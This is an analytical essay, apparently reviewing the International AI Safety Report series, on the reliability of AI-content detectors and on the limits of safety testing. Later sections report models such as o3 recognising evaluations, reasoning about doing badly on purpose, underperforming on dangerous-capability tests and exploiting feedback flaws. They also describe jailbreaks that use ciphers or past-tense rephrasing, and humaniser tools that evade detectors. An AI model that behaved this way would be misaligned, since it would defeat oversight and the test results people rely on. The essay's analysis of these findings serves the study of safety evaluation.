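- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled all 200 human texts in a sample that included news articles, research abstracts and Reddit posts. They also recognised every text that the researchers had generated with recent models.
- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that neither detector flagged any of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.
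- Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, gave Pangram 5,000 abstracts from 2009 to 2018, and it flagged one.

The third result is the most informative because it has the largest sample. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts in the long run would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on a sample of 200. The third result had one error in 5,000, so the true rate for such abstracts is probably no higher than 0.11%.

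These results concern a narrow kind of writing. Published abstracts have been edited, and old ones may be in a detector's training data, which companies keep secret. Karr and colleagues did not test groups of multilingual writers, so their result does not show that the bias Liang's team found has disappeared. Karr's team also found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Some of the flagged abstracts probably did involve AI, but nobody knows how many.

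Detectors also differ in performance. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram first of seven, with an overall score of 0.982, compared with 0.909 for GPTZero and 0.897 for Originality.ai, which flagged more human text. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) gives some support to the 2025 Report's warning about other languages, reporting a false positive rate of 8% for Originality.ai.

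### AI text that detectors miss

Two good detectors can label the same text differently. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero gave a different label to only ten of the human group, but it labelled 108 of the AI group human. The articles' true authorship was unknown, so either GPTZero missed many AI-generated articles or Pangram flagged too many human ones. Pangram's record on old abstracts makes the first explanation more likely.

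Nakajima and Mizuno studied what happens when a new model appears. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each of 4,000 old abstracts to its key points, then rewrite the abstract from those points. They then trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

Detectors trained on the same model version they were checking caught nearly all of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta and the newest in the study. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors.

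An institution could respond by training on every model it can find. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of doing this and also tested Pangram:

| Detector | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Meta's earlier models | 1% | 96.2% |
| 23 detectors, one per version, where any flag counts | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
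| Pangram | 0.02% | 79.8% |

Running 23 detectors at once adds up their false positives, while a single detector covering every model misses a third of the newest model's rewrites. Pangram almost never flags human writing as AI-generated, but it misses four in five AI texts. On GPT-5 text, it missed only 6.5%. Pangram retired the tested version at the end of September 2026, so its current product may perform differently.

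Pangram's miss rate had no significant relationship with a model's release date, and GPT-5 was the easiest of the 23 models to detect. The Interim Report had forecast that detection might get harder. In this study, detection failed suddenly at particular releases instead of getting steadily worse, so a detector's accuracy last year is a poor guide to its accuracy on a model released last month.

#### Polished and disguised text

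Many people write a text themselves and then have AI improve it. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrite 642 abstracts to improve the prose. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero, another detector, flagged 38% and 49%. When the model instead wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged more than 97% of them.

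Whether flagging an AI-polished text is an error depends on what the institution wants to know. The detector correctly detects that AI chose many of the words, but its result does not show whose ideas they express. The instructions also allowed more than grammar corrections, so a lighter edit might be flagged less often.

Karr and colleagues then ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humaniser" that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the rewritten abstracts. The researchers did not check whether these abstracts still made scientific sense, but a student could correct a few errors by hand. A student who openly uses AI to polish an essay may therefore be more likely to be punished than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

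Institutions already act on detector scores. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) without review. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions also look at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before punishing anyone.

"Unreliable" therefore still fairly describes many free text detectors, and text detectors used to catch people who try to evade them. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, four free detectors, including Binoculars, missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites. The word is too harsh for the best commercial detectors when they judge unaided English prose. The 2026 Report uses one phrase, "limited success rate", for all these cases. Most of the tests appeared after its cut-off, but it could already have separated false accusations from missed AI text.

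### Images, recordings and video

For other media, the evidence supports the series' pessimism about detectors. The 2026 Report cites *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that detectors did about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual tests. The study collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Freely available detectors scored 50% lower on these fakes than on older tests for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. The Report does not mention that commercial detectors did better, though they still fell short of human forensic specialists.

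Pirogov and Artemev, whom the Second Key Update cites, found similar results when they tested image detectors. They made more than 500,000 fake images with recent methods and measured how often a detector rated a fake as more suspicious than a genuine image. Guessing would score 50%, and fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60%. Ordinary JPEG compression made some detectors perform worse.

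Detectors for images, audio and video can thus still be called "unreliable", though this is more certain for free detectors than for commercial ones. Both studies used fakes from older generators than those people use in late 2026. If these detectors also fail on particular generator releases, as text detectors do, neither the good nor the bad results can be assumed to hold for current generators.

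### How well people recognise AI content

According to the 2026 Report, people now find it harder to tell AI content from real content. In one study it cites, participants mistook OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute chat. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they judged human partners to be human, because someone who always answered "human" would be wrong about every AI partner. A live chat also gives different clues from an essay.

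The Report's key information also says that listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid, whose study produced this figure, asked listeners whether a cloned voice and a real one belonged to the same person, and they said yes in about 80% of cases. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners recognised the AI voices about 60% of the time. Both results are worrying for anyone who gets a call from a supposed relative, but the second better measures whether people can spot AI. The Report adds that people often do no better than chance at detecting deepfakes, though combinations of video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone.

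Practice can make people much better at recognising AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used chatbots for writing judged whether each of 300 articles was AI-generated, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. They did better than most of the automatic detectors tested, even when the researchers disguised the AI text. Five experienced readers per article is more than most schools can afford, and the AI articles came from models that developers have since replaced. Still, the study appeared almost a year before the 2026 Report's cut-off, but the Report's passage on recognising AI content includes only the discouraging results.

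Warning labels can also help people spot deepfakes. The 2025 Report says that labels can help reduce the spread of misinformation, and cites a study in which they raised people's detection of deepfakes from 10.7% to 21.6%. The 2026 Report gives the same figures but calls the effect "modest" and points out that most people still failed to spot the deepfakes. The later description is fairer, since nearly four in five deepfakes went undetected by people who had seen a warning.

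## Whether safeguards can be shown to work

An error rate describes how a safeguard performed on one set of examples. A government deciding whether to allow a powerful AI system would want a stronger statement, for example that the system will help someone make a nerve agent less than once in a billion requests. The International AI Safety Report series has held since 2024 that nobody can make such statements about general-purpose AI.

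| Edition | On guarantees | On the evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | "no currently known method provides strong assurances or guarantees" | Spot checks "do not provide quantitative safety guarantees" |
| 2025 Report | "no practical technique to obtain even approximate guarantees yet" | Testing a system in every relevant use is "intractable" |
| Second Key Update | Overall effectiveness "remains uncertain" | "limited availability of shared metrics" |
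| 2026 Report | No "robust, quantifiable assurances" yet | Test performance "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk" |

The Interim Report's chapter on risk management stated that no single method could provide "full or partial guarantees of safety". The 2025 Report seems firmer because it gives this view more prominence, ruling out approximate guarantees as well as strong ones.

The Interim Report had called useful mathematical proofs of safety impossible with current methods. The 2025 Report is slightly more hopeful, stating that they "have yet to be demonstrated", but Bengio cites no new success that would explain the change. In July 2026, the UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs stated that science cannot currently guarantee safety.

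### What a guarantee would require

Other industries use numerical limits on risk. The Interim Report gives the example of nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Such a limit lets a publicly accountable body decide how much risk is acceptable and lets outside experts check the calculation.

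Engineers get that number for a reactor by estimating how often each part fails, then calculating how often the failures would combine into an accident. They can do this because people designed the reactor and know what each part is for. A general-purpose model instead gets its abilities from training. The 2025 Report likens developers' understanding of such a model to people's understanding of growing brains or cells, rather than of aeroplanes or power plants.

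Some researchers want to build AI differently, so that safety follows from the design. The Interim Report mentions these "safe-by-design" proposals only in general terms. In the 2025 Report, Bengio explains that they often combine three elements:

- A specification states which outcomes are acceptable and which are not.
- A world model predicts what would happen if the system took a given action.
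- A verifier checks each proposed action against the other two, and the system acts only if the action passes.

In symbols, the verifier might allow an action *a* in a situation *s* only if

$$P_M(\text{harm}\mid s,a)\le \varepsilon$$

Here *M* is the world model, "harm" is any outcome that the specification forbids, and *ε* is the largest risk allowed for one action.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir. The specification is that the water must never rise above the top of the dam. The world model contains the rules for how rain, inflow and gate positions change the water level. Before the system closes a gate, the verifier calculates the chance that the water will rise too high. If *ε* is one in a million and the system takes 10,000 actions, the total risk is at most 1%.

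That figure assumes that the world model is right. If there is a chance *δ* that it is wrong in some important way, such as ignoring that gates can jam, the limit after *T* actions becomes:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + T\varepsilon$$

With *δ* at 2%, the total risk could be as high as 3%, and a stricter verifier couldn't bring that limit below 2%. The verifier can't calculate *δ*, because it only checks actions against the model it has. A proof of safety therefore moves the uncertainty into the description of the world. This can still be a large improvement, since engineers can examine a written description of a reservoir much more easily than billions of parameters.

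This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot. A rule such as "Never help anyone build a weapon" is easy to write, and the 2025 Report allows for specifications in ordinary language, but a verifier would need an exact definition of help. The world model would also have to predict what a stranger will do after reading an explanation of how a virus spreads. The proposals therefore look most practical for systems with a narrow job in a well-understood setting, whereas the series is about general-purpose systems.

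Bengio sees two further advantages. A mathematical guarantee might hold in situations that did not arise in training, where test results are of little use. The approach could also produce AI that advances science without acting on its own, which would be easier to control. Bengio has a professional interest in this second idea because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on such systems. The 2025 Report nonetheless says that guaranteed safety would require significant technological advances and perhaps a different architecture from that of current systems.

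The 2026 Report gives these proposals less space. It has one short paragraph on mathematical proofs in its chapter on safeguards and, in a separate passage on loss of control, suggests using AI that does not act on its own to monitor AI that does. The change may be partly because David Dalrymple, a leading proponent of combining a specification, a world model and a verifier, was a senior adviser to the first two reports but not the third.

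### What tests can establish

Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests. A single successful jailbreak proves that the system has a weakness, but tests that find nothing are much harder to interpret.

Suppose a system passes *n* tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before that chance falls below 5%:

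$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, according to the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures this would mean in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
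| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a million uses. One failure would raise the number to about 4.7 million. Experts could not assess three million laboratory plans. Software could grade that many chatbot answers, but its grading errors would then matter more than the system's own errors.

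The calculation also depends on the tests being representative, and attackers do not send representative requests. Suppose a model always complies with harmful requests in a certain cipher, and one request in 100,000 uses that cipher. A developer who runs 1,000 representative tests has a 1% chance of including at least one such request. The developer will probably see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This is true, since the real rate is 0.001%, but an attacker who knows the cipher succeeds every time.

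Even for ordinary users, nobody knows how to draw a representative sample in advance. The 2025 Report notes that people speak thousands of languages and can type anything into a chatbot, and that systems which also accept images and sound can fail in many more ways. Tests such as the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models find more failures by covering many combinations of task, type of user and language, but Bengio thinks it is probably impossible to list every real situation.

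Red teams deal with attackers more directly because they deliberately search for weaknesses, but their results are hard to turn into a failure rate. The Interim Report explains that red teaming shows whether a model can produce a certain output, not how often it will do so in real use or how much harm would follow. The 2026 Report adds that the results depend on the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when the team had little time or access.

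### Two meanings of "evaluation gap"

Both full reports describe an "evaluation gap", but they use the term differently. In the 2025 Report, the gap is between how thorough safety tests were and how thorough they needed to be for the rules and company commitments that relied on them. In the 2026 Report, it is between a system's performance in tests before release and its performance in the real world. A company could close the first gap by running more tests, but this would not close the second if those tests measured the wrong thing.

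The 2026 Report gives several examples. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more sympathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests hardly changed. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models that had done well on such tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Other researchers found that putting a harmful request in the past tense could bypass a model's safety training.

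The gap can mislead in both directions. Standard tests often make a system look more useful than it is, because they leave out the complications of real work. The greater worry for safety is that tests make a system look less dangerous than it is.

Testing can also be dangerous. The 2026 Report notes that evaluators may have to prompt a model to attempt dangerous activities to find out whether it can carry them out. The breach of Hugging Face's systems later that year happened during an evaluation. A more realistic test gives better evidence about real use but may need stronger barriers between the model and the outside world.

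### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. The First Key Update covers evidence against this assumption. It discusses the difficulty of overseeing more advanced models, some of which had shown signs in laboratory studies of recognising when researchers were testing them. Most of the Update is about progress in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, and the implications for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

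The 2026 Report treats this as one of the year's main developments and states that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct". At least 16 people who wrote the First Key Update also worked on the 2026 Report, but the evidence comes from a wider group, since both AI developers and outside evaluators had observed the behaviour.

The 2026 Report reprints two examples from a study of OpenAI's o3 by Schoen and colleagues. In one test, o3 had to answer questions about dangerous subjects after being warned that a high score might lead to the removal of some of its abilities. Its chain of thought included reasoning about whether this was a test of alignment and whether to do badly on purpose. In the other, researchers gave o3 unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. Its chain of thought included remarks that the tasks made no sense and might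 be a test.

A person given senseless tasks would also suspect a test, so part of the problem may be that the tests are poorly designed. But researchers noticed o3's suspicions only because they appeared in its chain of thought. A model might recognise a test without writing this down, so counting such remarks could underestimate how often models recognise tests.

Recognising a test matters most if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. The table shows what a developer would see in 1,000 tests.

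| Share of tests the model recognises | Expected failures in 1,000 tests | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 2 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

In the last case, the developer would probably see no failures and conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate was below 0.3%, when the rate in real use was nearly seven times that. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test conditions.

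Models may also underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Companies use such scores to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so a model that underperforms could be released without them, even if the safeguards might have worked.

These results come mostly from artificial settings. According to Bengio and colleagues, models that try to deceive their testers in the laboratory usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and current systems do not consistently show such behaviour in ordinary use. The evidence therefore gives more reason to distrust reassuring test results than to think today's models are hiding serious dangers.

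Researchers have tried to design tests that expose this behaviour and to train models out of it. The 2026 Report says early attempts reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, and penalising models for it may teach them to hide it, as feedback on their written reasoning may. In 2025, Anthropic began examining models' internal states for signs that they recognised a test. If this became reliable, a developer could set aside the tests a model had recognised and judge it on the rest. But the 2026 Report says such methods are not known to work as well as other ways of evaluating a model.

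Another option is field-testing, or observing a system in its real working environment. There may then be no artificial test for the model to detect, but any harm it causes is real. Field-testing is therefore better for studying errors that people can correct than for studying whether a model will help someone with weapons.

### The lack of shared measures

The Second Key Update attributes the uncertainty about safeguards to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods for tracking how well safeguards work over time. It also says that models and attacks change so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

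This diagnosis fits the evidence on jailbreaks, where one source reports the share of attacks that succeed within ten attempts and another reports the hours an expert needs to succeed. A shared measure would need fixed levels of attacker skill, time and tools, and a definition of success. Developers could then compare two safeguards, or the same safeguard a year apart.

But a shared measure would not guarantee safety. If the attacks in a standard test became public, developers could train against them, and scores would improve more than safety did. If testers kept changing the attacks to prevent this, results from different years would be harder to compare. With a good measure, a government could know which of two systems is harder to misuse and still not know whether either is safe enough.

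A safety case is a structured argument that brings together different kinds of evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already have to make them. The developer identifies the hazards, works out how each could lead to harm and presents evidence that the safeguards are good enough. This puts the burden of proof on the developer instead of on critics.

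In a safety case for an AI model, the main claim might be that the model will not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer could support this with evidence that the model refuses most such requests, that filters catch most of the rest, and that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. The argument shows how each piece of evidence supports the claim and where evidence is missing. However, most of the evidence comes from tests, so a safety case has the same weaknesses as the tests behind it.

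The Interim Report warned that safety cases often leave out important risks, and that a regulator needs technical expertise to judge them. It suggested having independent experts write an opposing "risk case". By November 2025, several leading developers mentioned safety cases in their plans for managing risk. However, the Second Key Update describes adoption as limited and says people still dispute whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

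The update also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgment, but few published their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world results. Other research found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without one, a company could leave its safety case unchanged after an incident that contradicts it.

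### More capable systems

Evidence that a safeguard works is evidence about the models it was tested on. In its conclusion, the 2026 Report says it is "unclear" whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems, and it describes current risk management techniques as "improving but insufficient".

Some safeguards may get weaker as models improve. The 2026 Report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they receive. They may also become better at recognising tests. But more capable AI could also help defenders by finding weaknesses before release or checking another model's work.

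The Interim Report had already said it was unclear whether people could oversee AI that surpasses human experts. Some experiments on scalable oversight use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, on the assumption that people would fare similarly with AI more capable than themselves. Researchers can't test that assumption fully until such AI exists.
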